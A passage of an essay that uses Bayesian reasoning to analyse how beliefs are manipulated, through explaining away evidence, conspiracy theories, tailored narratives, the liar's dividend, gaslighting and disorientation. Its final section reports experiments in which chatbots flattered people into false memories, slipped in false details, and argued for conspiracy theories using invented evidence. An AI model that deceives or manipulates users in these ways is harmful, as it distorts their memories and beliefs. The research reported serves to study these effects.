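But her new belief also means that she should become suspicious if no pamphlet appears. The probability of silence is 0.7 for a corrupt leader and 0.1 for an honest one, a ratio of 7, so a year without accusations should raise her credence in corruption from 0.2 to 0.64. If citizens reasoned this consistently, the regime would have to print pamphlets against its own leader to avoid suspicion. Most citizens probably don't, and anyone who is reassured by both accusations and silence is making the same mistake as the sister who read the pamphlet and admired the leader more.

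The reversal also makes it harder to help such a person. Raimondi warns that giving indoctrinated people the proper education they missed can backfire, because their way of reasoning turns the new material into further support for what they already believe.

### Neptune, Vulcan and a bad harvest

Scientists explain away contrary evidence too, and sometimes they are right to. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would account for the difference, and a year later astronomers observed Neptune. Le Verrier then tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity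 later explained the oddity.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses these cases to introduce auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect a theory to what people observe. Newton's theory predicts an orbit only when combined with assumptions about which planets exist. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. People can therefore keep the theory by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis.

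Probability theory determines how to divide the blame. Let h be the main claim, a the auxiliary hypothesis, and d the failure of a prediction that was certain to succeed if both were true. Gershman takes a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which assumes that d tells us only that h and a are not both true:

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose the leader promises that his farming plan will double the harvest. A follower is 90% sure that the plan is sound and 60% sure that local officials will carry it out honestly, and she thinks they are equally likely to be honest whether or not the plan is sound. The harvest will double if both are true, and otherwise it certainly won't. When the harvest fails, her credence in the plan falls, by the formula, only from 0.9 to 0.78, while her credence in the officials falls from 0.6 to 0.13. A neighbour who started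 at 50% on the plan, and agreed with her about the officials, should drop to 0.29 on the plan and only to 0.43 on the officials. The same failed harvest therefore leads her to blame mainly the officials and him to blame mainly the plan.

Gershman stresses that the follower's strong initial belief is enough to produce this result, even without wishful thinking. He argues that stubbornness alone doesn't prove people are irrational, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they really are this rational. He accepts that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings.

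One experiment he describes does show that people use auxiliary hypotheses when given them. Dorfman and colleagues (2018) had people choose repeatedly between two mines that produced either gold or rocks. They told some players that a bandit would sometimes replace the mine's contents with rocks, and others that a generous tycoon would sometimes replace them with gold. The players didn't know on which turns this happened. They learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon's game than in the bandit's, as they should have, since the bandit was another possible explanation for the rocks. Overall, they also tended to learn more from good news than from bad, which may reflect ordinary optimism.

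### The cost of another excuse

An excuse that was unlikely beforehand doesn't become likely because somebody needs it. Gershman says the analysis has no separate category for "ad hoc" hypotheses. All that matters is how probable a hypothesis was to begin with and how well it predicts what happened. The hypothesis that Neptune existed did well on both counts, and the hypothesis that Vulcan existed did too for a time.

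Failures become harder to explain away as they accumulate. Suppose the leader appoints new officials every year, with a 40% chance each time that they will sabotage the plan. If the harvest fails four times, the follower can keep her faith in the plan only by supposing that he appointed saboteurs four times running. The middle column of the table shows how her credence in the plan changes. The last column shows the credence of a follower whose newspapers have persuaded her that the chance of sabotage is 95% every year.

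| Failed harvests | Credence in the plan, if sabotage is 40% likely each year | Credence in the plan, if sabotage is 95% likely each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The first follower gives up on the plan after a few years, however much she believed in it at the start, while the second hardly changes her mind. The newspapers only have to keep sabotage plausible and never have to mention the plan. This is how ongoing manipulation differs from an ordinary strong belief, as we would expect from Yaffe's account of a manipulator who corrects his victim's drifting.

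Blaming a lasting conspiracy protects the plan much better than blaming a run of bad luck. If the follower starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that a single gang of saboteurs works every year, her confidence in the plan falls to 78% after the first failed harvest and stays there however many more fail.

Attacking the source of the evidence is similarly efficient. Gershman compares accusations of "fake news" with attacks on a measuring device, because both discredit every future report from the source. He also thinks the tobacco industry used this strategy against research on smoking. But people can have good reasons for distrusting an instrument. In the 1920s, assistants of the physicist Hans Pettersson reported flashes on a screen, which would have been evidence that atoms were emitting particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. James Chadwick settled the matter by showing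 that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been present. Chadwick tested his explanation in a way that could have proved it wrong, which a regime that blames saboteurs for every bad harvest rarely does.

### Conspiracies that predict their own refutation

A conspiracy theory often includes an explanation of the evidence against it, because real conspirators would try to hide what they did. M. Giulia Napolitano argues in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (2021) that this sets conspiracy theories apart. She defines a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy, held in such a way that no counter-evidence could change it. By this definition, somebody who believes that President Nixon's staff covered up the Watergate burglary is not a conspiracy theorist if she would change her mind on learning that the tapes were forged.

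Napolitano accepts that anyone who suspects a conspiracy should expect to meet some misleading evidence. What she denies is that this could justify dismissing all of it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a company has covered up a chemical leak. Ten investigators look into it, and each finds nothing. If there was no leak, they were bound to find nothing. If there was one, the company had a 70% chance of fooling or bribing each of them, separately. The chance that it managed all ten is

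0.7 × 0.7 × … × 0.7 (ten times) = 0.03

Her credence should therefore fall from 0.5 to about 0.03. She can keep it higher by treating the ten as a single source, which the company controls through one regulator. But she then needs a reason to believe the company has that much power, which is a larger claim than the one she started with. Believers who expand the conspiracy each time new evidence arrives often treat the larger version as no less likely than the smaller one.

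Napolitano's definition fits the citizen who is certain of a plot, but it may leave out many people we would ordinarily call conspiracy theorists. Somebody can be very stubborn about the moon landings and still be willing to change her mind if given stronger evidence than anyone has offered, and some believers have become less sure after talking with a chatbot. Calling a person's belief self-insulating just because she rejected a critic's evidence is therefore risky, since she may have found a flaw in the evidence or considered the critic untrustworthy.

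### How shared evidence can drive people apart

Two people who hold different auxiliary hypotheses can react to the same evidence in opposite ways. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives an example. Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning, but they reach opposite conclusions without either of them reasoning badly. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is the better player.

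The same evidence can move two people in opposite directions only if something besides the main question affects what the evidence means. If Alice and Bob agree on how probable a piece of evidence is under each answer, it has the same likelihood ratio for both, and they must move in the same direction however far apart they started. Two citizens who share a view of plots but start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 for corruption will both move upwards when they read the pamphlet.

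Jern and colleagues apply this to a famous 1979 experiment. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both sides became more confident in the view they already held, and many psychologists took this as clear evidence of bias.

The alternative explanation depends on what people think of experts. Suppose Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't. Jern and colleagues assume that when the experts are right, nine studies in ten agree with them, and that when they are wrong, their bias splits the results evenly. Conflicting studies are then a sign that the experts are wrong. Because Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, conflicting studies raise her confidence in it from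 80% to 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, goes from 20% to 12%.

In a 1975 study, Daniel Batson had people read a story in which church leaders hid new evidence against the divinity of Jesus. The more religious readers became more certain of their faith, and the less religious became less certain. Jern and colleagues give an explanation close to the reversal of the pamphlet. A Christian may expect that people will keep attacking her faith if it is true, and the story fits that expectation. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, a believer's confidence in the faith rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and a sceptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

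Jern and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation shows that the participants were thinking this way. They therefore ran their own experiment, with 417 people recruited online, in which they controlled what people assumed. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one version, one result pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the less likely class. It makes sense to dismiss the rare-disease result as an error and become more confident in the likelier class.

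When Jern and colleagues also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of people in this version became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose results gave no reason to prefer either test. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident, as 40% of people wrongly did. People therefore moved somewhat in the direction Bayes' rule implies, but many didn't follow it.

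In a less artificial case, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, tested how Australians and Americans responded to information about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, the information narrowed disagreement, because supporters of free markets, who were more doubtful to begin with, increased their acceptance of human-caused warming more than opponents did. In the United States, it raised most people's estimates of how far scientists agree, but strong supporters of unregulated markets became less accepting of human-caused warming. Using a model fitted to the data, Cook and Lewandowsky attributed this drop to active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of American conservatives. Someone who thinks scientists are coordinating a deception can take their agreement as more evidence of it.

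Other people encourage such distrust. Gershman gives the example of emails that somebody stole from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and released. Many people took the emails to suggest that scientists were manipulating their data. In a later survey, more than half of Americans agreed that scientists had changed their results to make global warming look worse.

Still, consensus messages seem to backfire only rarely. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* studied more than 10,000 people and found that the messages corrected many misperceptions of what scientists think, and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it. They worked best on people who were less familiar with the message and had less accurate ideas of the consensus, including people on the political right and people who trusted climate scientists less.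 The American reversal is therefore better evidence of how distrust can affect a small group than of how most sceptics react.

These models cannot explain predictable polarisation. Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's possible future credences must average out to her current one, as the judge's did. A student who expects four years at a conservative college to make her more conservative should therefore already be more conservative. Yet *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* observes that we can often predict how people's opinions will develop, because they sort themselves into like-minded places and professions. Jern and colleagues can explain why a particular study divides its readers, but not why a reader could have known in advance which way it would move her. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can still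 be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to do so.

Starting with the assumptions used to interpret the evidence may help to persuade an opponent. Freeborn (2026), in *Change My View*, examined 3,051 debates on an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds. Concessions and empathy were associated with more changes of mind, and direct challenges with fewer. Freeborn interprets this to mean that concessions bring the two sides' background assumptions closer together. The debates alone can't establish this, because people may also concede more to opponents who already seem willing to listen.

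### Supplying the story that fits

The discussion so far assumes that people already have an alternative explanation. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), ask what happens when an interested party provides one after everyone has seen the evidence. The persuader in their model can tell the receiver how to interpret the facts, but can't hide or invent any.

The receiver starts with her own story, or "model", about how the evidence came about. She adopts the persuader's story if it makes the known evidence at least as probable as her own does, given what she believed before seeing it. Having adopted it, she applies Bayes' rule as the story directs. In symbols, she switches from her own model d to the proposed model m if

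P(evidence | m) ≥ P(evidence | d)

where both probabilities use her original credence in each possibility. The probability that a story gives to the evidence is its fit.

The citizen starts at 0.2, so the fit of her own story is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.42. The table compares this fit with the fit of three stories other people might offer her after she has read the pamphlet.

| Story | Probability of the pamphlet if he is corrupt | Probability if he is honest | Fit | Credence in corruption under this story |
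|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Enemies attack every leader | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Enemies attack honest leaders and spare corrupt ones | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Hardly anyone attacks an honest leader | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

She will adopt either of the regime's two stories, because both fit better than her own. She will reject the dissident's story in the last row, even if it is true, because it makes the pamphlet too surprising to someone who thought the leader was probably honest. No story she would accept can raise her credence that the leader is corrupt above 0.2/0.42, or about 0.48. This is because a corrupt leader can contribute at most 0.2 to a story's fit, and the total must be at least 0.42. The regime can lower her credence to zero with a story in which only honest leaders face pamphlets, which has a fit of 0.8.

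Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that persuaders face a trade-off between how well a story fits the evidence and how far it moves the receiver's beliefs. Under the best-fitting story, the evidence was certain to appear whatever the truth is, so the receiver's beliefs don't change. When several persuaders compete, each has to offer a better fit than the others, which tends to push them towards stories that make the evidence meaningless. A debate between the regime and its critics may therefore leave the citizen thinking that the pamphlet proves nothing either way.

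The receiver's mistake is ignoring how plausible the persuader's story was before he needed it. Suppose she had initially given a 5% chance to his story, that enemies attack honest leaders and spare corrupt ones, and a 95% chance to her own. If she weighed both stories by Bayes' rule, she would still end up at 0.40 after reading the pamphlet. Because she adopts his story outright, she ends up at 0.08. She should also consider that he wrote the story after reading the pamphlet, and could have written a different one for a different pamphlet.

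Kai Barron and Tilman Fries tested the idea in *Narrative Persuasion* (2023) with participants who played advisers and investors. An investor had to estimate a company's chances of success from its past record, knowing that those chances might have changed along the way. An adviser sent the investor an explanation of the record, and some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was too high or too low. The explanations changed investors' beliefs, and were more persuasive when they fitted the record better. Advisers anticipated this and tailored misleading explanations to the record.

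Such tailoring works because a false explanation that also accounts for luck can fit the record better than the true one. Suppose a company has always had an even chance of success each year. It happened to succeed in two of its first seven years and in all of the last three. The probability of that exact record is 1 in 1,024. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic can say that a new manager arrived after the seventh year and raised the chance of success from 30% to 100%. If that were true, the probability of the record would be about 0.015, roughly fifteen times as high.

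### Calling a true scandal false

The simplest way for a politician to explain away an embarrassing report is to say that somebody made it up. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of lying in this way the "liar's dividend". They thought it would grow as people learned about deepfakes, since anyone who knows that convincing fakes exist can dismiss a genuine video as fake.

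In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) looked for this benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. They showed people real reports of insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some then read a statement, invented for the experiment, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, while the other blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally behind the politician.

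Among people who had read about the scandal, both the appeal to uncertainty and the attack on opponents raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing. The appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in an exact repeat, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. Political psychologists would call these effects small to medium. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

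Video was harder to explain away. When people had watched the politician make the remarks, appealing to uncertainty failed in both experiments, while attacking opponents failed in the first but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in the second. Across the experiments, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial, but a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

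It is less clear that the politicians gained by explaining the scandal away. Schiff and colleagues had expected the lie to work mainly by making people doubt the story, but their results on belief varied with how they asked the question. The lie generally didn't reduce trust in the media. Some supporters may have wanted a reason to stand by the politician, or liked seeing him fight back. In that case, the lie changed how much the scandal mattered to them more than whether they believed it.

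A later experiment in Germany did find a dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine someone online had accused the speaker of being drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, while those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was fake.

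This doesn't overturn the American result, because Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, not with silence. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so some of the difference may come from the damage the apology did. The participants also didn't know the politicians, whereas half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar. Grohmann and colleagues ran the study in early 2024, when more people had heard of deepfakes than in 2021, and video may have become easier to dismiss. We would learn much more from an experiment that compared the lie with silence, using current videos.

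The results also suggest that doubt about the video explained little of the benefit to the liar. In an exploratory analysis, doubt accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points by which the deepfake claim raised ratings of the liar's leadership.

Conversely, a true explanation can fail to undo the effect of false evidence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing, such as a crime. The video continued to influence them despite warnings that it was fake. By Bayes' rule, a viewer who accepts such a warning should return to what she thought before seeing the confession, but an innocent person can't rely on her doing so.

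## Making people distrust their own judgement

Warnings and excuses usually discredit one pamphlet or newspaper at a time, so a person can still look for evidence elsewhere. A manipulator who makes her doubt her own memory, eyesight or reasoning doesn't have to discredit each source separately.

The best-known way to make people distrust their own judgement is gaslighting, which takes its name from a 1938 play by Patrick Hamilton and the 1944 film *Gaslight*. In the film, Paula and her husband Gregory live in the house of her aunt, whom he secretly murdered. He often pretends to go out, then searches the attic for the aunt's jewels. Paula sees the gaslights dim downstairs when he lights the attic lamps, and she hears his footsteps, but Gregory tells her that she is imagining things. He also makes it look as if she has been hiding or stealing things around the house. When he confronts her,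 she cannot remember doing it, which seems to confirm that her memory is failing.

### Why self-distrust weakens all evidence at once

Paula could find out about the attic by watching the lamps, asking the maid or reading Gregory's letters. She would have to remember how bright the lamps were before, judge whether the maid is honest, and work out what the letters imply. If Gregory discredits the maid, the lamps and the letters are still as informative as before. If he convinces Paula that her mind is failing, everything she learns counts for less, including evidence she hasn't come across yet, because her supposed illness is an undercutting defeater for all of it.

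Suppose she starts at even odds that somebody is in the attic. If her mind is sound, she will get a sign such as a dimming lamp with probability 0.9 if somebody is there and 0.1 if nobody is. She thinks that if her mind is failing, she will have such impressions half the time, whether or not anybody is there. The table shows how one sign, or three separate signs, should affect her credence.

| Credence that her mind is sound | Likelihood ratio of one sign | Credence in an intruder after one sign | Credence after three signs |
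|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If Gregory had discredited only the maid, the other two signs would still have brought Paula's confidence to 0.99. In the third row, all three signs leave it at 0.62.

Paula could recover if the signs kept agreeing. Ten matching signs would bring her to 0.98 even in the third row, because a mind that produced impressions at random would be very unlikely to produce ten that matched. But she has to trust her memory of them. Gregory can also tell her that mad people have very consistent delusions, and if she believes him, the ten signs give her almost no information.

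Gregory needs Paula to doubt all her judgements except her judgement that he is honest and sensible, though. If she doubted that too, she would have no reason to follow him. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, mentions a related paradox, that somebody who concludes that her judgement is unreliable has used that judgement to reach the conclusion.

### Threats or evidence

In an influential 2014 paper, the philosopher Kate Abramson argued that gaslighters cannot tolerate even the possibility of disagreement from certain people. A gaslighter therefore tries to leave his victim with no position from which she could disagree. In Abramson's view, "That's crazy" is closer to an order than to testimony, and the victim's motive to accept it comes from a threat, which he may never state openly, rather than from evidence. *On Gaslighting* (Abramson 2024) examines gaslighting as a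 distinctive moral phenomenon.

Her example comes from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*. Pat, a golfer, has just lost a close tournament, and her fiancé Collier suggests that she has worked long enough and might as well marry him now. She says she has to be in charge of herself. He asks what the good of that is, tells her not to "think it under", and opens his newspaper. He has let her see that she might lose him, but has given her no evidence that she judges things badly.

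Spear agrees with much of this but thinks it leaves out why Pat would change her mind. A threat could make her give up golf, but it could hardly make her believe that she is unfit to run her own life unless she also thought that Collier saw her situation more clearly than she did. If she took the newspaper as a sign that he didn't understand her, he might still control what she did, but he would not have gaslit her. Gregory relies much more openly on evidence, all of it false.

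Spear is right about belief, but the threats Abramson describes still matter, because a frightened person may avoid asking whether the man she depends on is reliable. Spear accepts that threats can cloud a victim's judgement in this way.

Spear and Abramson also differ slightly on intention. Spear says the gaslighter wants control, and wants his victim to agree with him as well as obey him. Abramson allows that he may not be conscious of trying to undermine her. *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Hill 2024) describes a theory by Kirk-Giannini that requires even less. The speaker must intend to communicate some claim, and the listener must know that if it is true, she has good reason to think she lacks basic competence in some area. He must know neither that the claim is true nor that she is incompetent, and she must give his word significant weight. This seems too broad, because a husband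 who sincerely but wrongly tells his wife that she has told the same story four times today could meet every condition.

In *Workplace gaslighting*, a review of definitions from many fields, Popat and Pandey (2026) also don't require proof of intention, because an employer often couldn't provide it. They separate what the gaslighter does from what the target experiences, since some targets never doubt themselves. They require the behaviour to trivialise a person's work or concerns and to have the potential to cause distress or other harm. They exclude a supervisor's critical review if it is based on evidence. But a boss who sneers at everyone's complaints could meet both conditions without giving anyone a reason to question their memory, so the definition may be more useful to a personnel department than for explaining how people lose trust in themselves.

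### When it is reasonable to give way

Spear compares the victim's position to a disagreement between equals. For example, two friends of similar ability might split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Some philosophers think both should become less confident, while others think each may stick to their own answer. But Paula and Gregory disagree about whether Paula's mind works, and she can't consider that question without using her mind.

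Nobody can check their own faculties without using them. Spear draws on Linda Zagzebski, who argues that any attempt to prove one's own faculties reliable is therefore circular. It is still rational to trust them by default, and to stop trusting them if, for example, one's memories keep contradicting each other.

Sometimes a person should accept other people's doubts about their judgement. If doctors tell a man that he has early Alzheimer's disease, and his family reminds him of particular things he has forgotten, he would be arrogant to ignore them, though he should doubt himself only as far as the evidence suggests. Gregory forges this sort of evidence, so Spear accepts that it may be reasonable for someone in Paula's position to doubt herself.

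Pat's case is different. Spear proposes that a person should accept that her judgement is *broadly* unsound only for reasons that bear on whether it is, and wanting to keep a fiancé isn't such a reason. If she gives up on her judgement altogether, she also can't trust it to tell her whether keeping him is worth it. The rule still allows people to defer to a friend who has better eyesight or is better with figures.

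Spear adds a suggestion from Robert Pasnau that trusting oneself is valuable in its own right, which may permit a victim to keep trusting their own judgement despite some real evidence against it. This would support Paula's trust in herself, but it would equally support that of the man with Alzheimer's, who might be better off listening to his doctors.

Spear concludes that some victims are partly responsible for giving way, if they had good enough reasons to resist and were psychologically able to act on them. He insists that this does not reduce the gaslighter's blame, and thinks many victims lack either such reasons or the ability to act on them. Victims' responsibility is a less pressing question on Abramson's account, because a victim who yields to a threat has been given little evidence to weigh.

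### Learning from staged surprises

In 2025, Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz published a psychological theory of gaslighting which suggests that victims are quite ordinary people. They treat gaslighting as a learning process, according to McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025). The mind constantly predicts what will happen and adjusts when it is wrong. People expect someone they love to behave in certain ways. The gaslighter surprises his victim by behaving differently, then suggests that she is surprised because she has a poor grip on reality, and after enough repetitions she believes it.

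Paula's missing objects show why trust matters so much here. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that her memory is failing, a 1% chance that Gregory is moving things, and a 94% chance of neither. In any week, something goes missing with probability 0.4 in the first two cases and 0.1 in the third. After three such weeks in a row, her credences should be

- 0.67 that her memory is failing
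- 0.13 that Gregory is doing it
- 0.20 that neither is true

Paula still thinks a failing memory is five times as likely as a deceitful husband, as she did at the start. More missing objects will never change that, because both explanations predict them equally well. She needs evidence that one explanation predicts better than the other, such as noticing that the lamps dim only after Gregory has left. In the film *Gaslight*, a detective eventually sees the light change for himself.

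Klein says that gaslighting could therefore happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person. He expects later research may find that some people are more vulnerable, perhaps because of past trauma or the way they form attachments, and he hopes it will test the parts of the theory. His description of gaslighters "making use of that surprise" makes gaslighting sound deliberate, but the victim would learn the same lesson from a man who blamed her out of habit. The theory also doesn't settle Spear's question about rationality, since a normal learning process can lead people to believe things they had no good reason to believe.

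### Confessing to something that never happened

A stranger can also make people doubt their memory, at least of something small. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, a 1996 paper by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, people did a reaction-time task on a computer at a fast or slow pace. The experimenter then falsely accused them of damaging the computer by pressing a forbidden key, and all of them denied it at first. In some cases, a second person who secretly worked for the experimenters said she had seen them press it.

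Kassin and Kiechel distinguished between signing a confession, believing it, and remembering details of an act that never took place. Among participants who had worked slowly and had no witness against them, 35% signed, but nobody believed the confession or invented details. Among participants who had worked fast and faced a witness, everyone signed, 65% came to believe the confession, and 35% invented details.

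A signature alone proves little, because people may sign to end an awkward conversation. The other two figures are more disturbing. People had some reason to believe the witness, since hardly anyone remembers every key they press when working fast, and she had no apparent motive to lie. But those who supplied details went beyond what she told them, and now had a "memory" that seemed to back her up.

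Participants in the experiment were accused only of a slip of the finger, and convincing someone that she had robbed a bank would presumably be much harder. Wrongful convictions show that innocent people do confess to serious crimes, but the experiment can't show how many of them believe their confessions.

### A chatbot that praised wrong answers

Psychologists have known for decades that misleading questions can change what witnesses remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change memories more effectively than a questionnaire. They showed 200 people a silent film of a shop robbery and divided them into four groups. The first group answered 25 questions on a form, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car,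 although the robbers had come on foot. The second group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third from a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The fourth went straight to the memory test.

Chan and colleagues told the language model to agree with whatever people answered. When someone agreed that there had been a car, the model told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably recorded it, and praised their attention to detail. The table gives the average number of false memories out of five.

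| Group | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The agreeable chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning, and significantly more than the scripted chatbot. The gap narrowed over the next week because people who had used the form, or faced no misleading questions, made more mistakes. Even then, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were more confident of their false memories than those who had faced no questions. The study had no human interviewer for comparison, so a friendly policeman who praised wrong answers might have distorted memories just as much.

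In a 2025 experiment, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped false details into the conversation, and they formed more false memories than people who had read a misleading summary. The researchers had set up the chatbot to mislead, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary chatbots distort people's memories.

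False memories of this kind harm people differently from gaslighting. In the 2024 study, people in all four groups were about equally confident in their *true* memories, so the chatbot had not taught anyone to distrust their memory. A witness who now falsely remembers a car will defend it as something she saw for herself and judge other people's testimony against it.

### Disorientation

A person can also become disoriented when nobody has attacked her mind. Harris uses "disorientation" to mean not knowing whom to trust, what to believe or how to find out. It can arise unintentionally when several parties with different aims compete to control what people see, but it can also be deliberate. Harris cites research on Russian propaganda, at home and abroad, that describes confusing the audience as part of the strategy. In a piece for the Blog of the APA, he suggests that confusion appeals to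 modern propagandists because people can often get round censorship and tend to grow suspicious of it.

Suppose a town has four newspapers, each of which gets a disputed story right 80% of the time. A reader at even odds who sees one report should move to 0.80. If the regime discredits one paper, she can read any of the other three and still get to 0.80. If it instead launches sixteen papers that look just like the real ones and print claims at random, the chance that a report she picks up is right falls to

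(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.56

The honest papers are as accurate as ever, but she can't tell which ones they are, so the regime hasn't needed to criticize them.

A regime that wants people to believe something in particular does better to discredit one rival, because people can still trust somebody else. Flooding the town with worthless information also makes the regime's own announcements harder to believe, so it suits a regime that is content for people to believe nothing and stay at home.

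Harris thinks that evidence may come to matter less to disoriented people. Some stop asking whether a view is true and endorse it to show loyalty to their side, which makes public debate even more confusing for others. Someone who keeps her belief despite a lot of misleading counter-evidence may still lose some of her justification for it, as with any false defeater.

Sometimes people doubt their own judgement simply because they realise how much others control what they see. Descartes imagined a deceiver who controlled all his experience, and the mere possibility raised doubts. Harris thinks distrust of honest scientists can begin the same way.

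### The feeling of having understood

Self-distrust and disorientation leave a person unsure what to think. Nguyen describes an opposite danger in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought about a subject for long enough. Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity often serves as that signal. When ideas seem to fit together and explanations come easily, people stop investigating.

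Someone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore end an inquiry early. Nguyen compares this to food that manufacturers design to taste better than anything nutritious. His main examples are conspiracy theories and simple numerical measures of complicated things. A conspiracy theory lets believers explain almost any event in a sentence. A university ranking lets a student compare two colleges at a glance, and she may never ask what the number leaves out.

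The regime's belief that forbids doubt makes further thought seem wicked to the citizen, whereas a story that feels clear only has to make it seem unnecessary. Someone who finds a story clear may be willing to consider contrary evidence fairly when it turns up, but she won't go looking for it. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news behaved much like this, although we don't know that a feeling of clarity was the reason.

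False clarity may also attract people who have been disoriented for a long time, because a simple story offers them relief. This is plausible but would need testing.

Nguyen advises becoming suspicious of ideas that are too satisfying, as a careful eater learns to be suspicious of food that is too delicious. But true explanations can also be very satisfying. The periodic table made sense of many confusing facts about the elements, and a chemist who distrusted it for that reason would have made a mistake. Chemists could also use the table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements, and then look for them.

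## What AI persuaders do in a single conversation

The warnings and excuses described so far take a person time to think up and deliver, but a chatbot can write one in seconds and fit it to whatever its user has just typed. In most experiments on how far chatbots can move people's opinions, participants rate a claim from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for five to fifteen minutes, and rate it again.

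An experiment like this shows whether a participant's belief has changed, but not whether the chatbot only gave her evidence, true or false, or also changed how she will treat later evidence. To find out, we have to look at what the chatbot did in each experiment and what the researchers measured afterwards.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories and for them

In the best-known early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued against it. They reported that belief in the theories fell and that the effect was still present at a follow-up two months later. In experiments of this kind, people who talk to the model about something unrelated hardly change their minds. The model worked mainly by supplying facts, which suggests that many believers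 are more open to evidence than Napolitano's definition of a conspiracy theorist allows. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories that are still taking shape.

Language models can also argue people into such theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating the chance that it was true between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model, assigned a side at random, then argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

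| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
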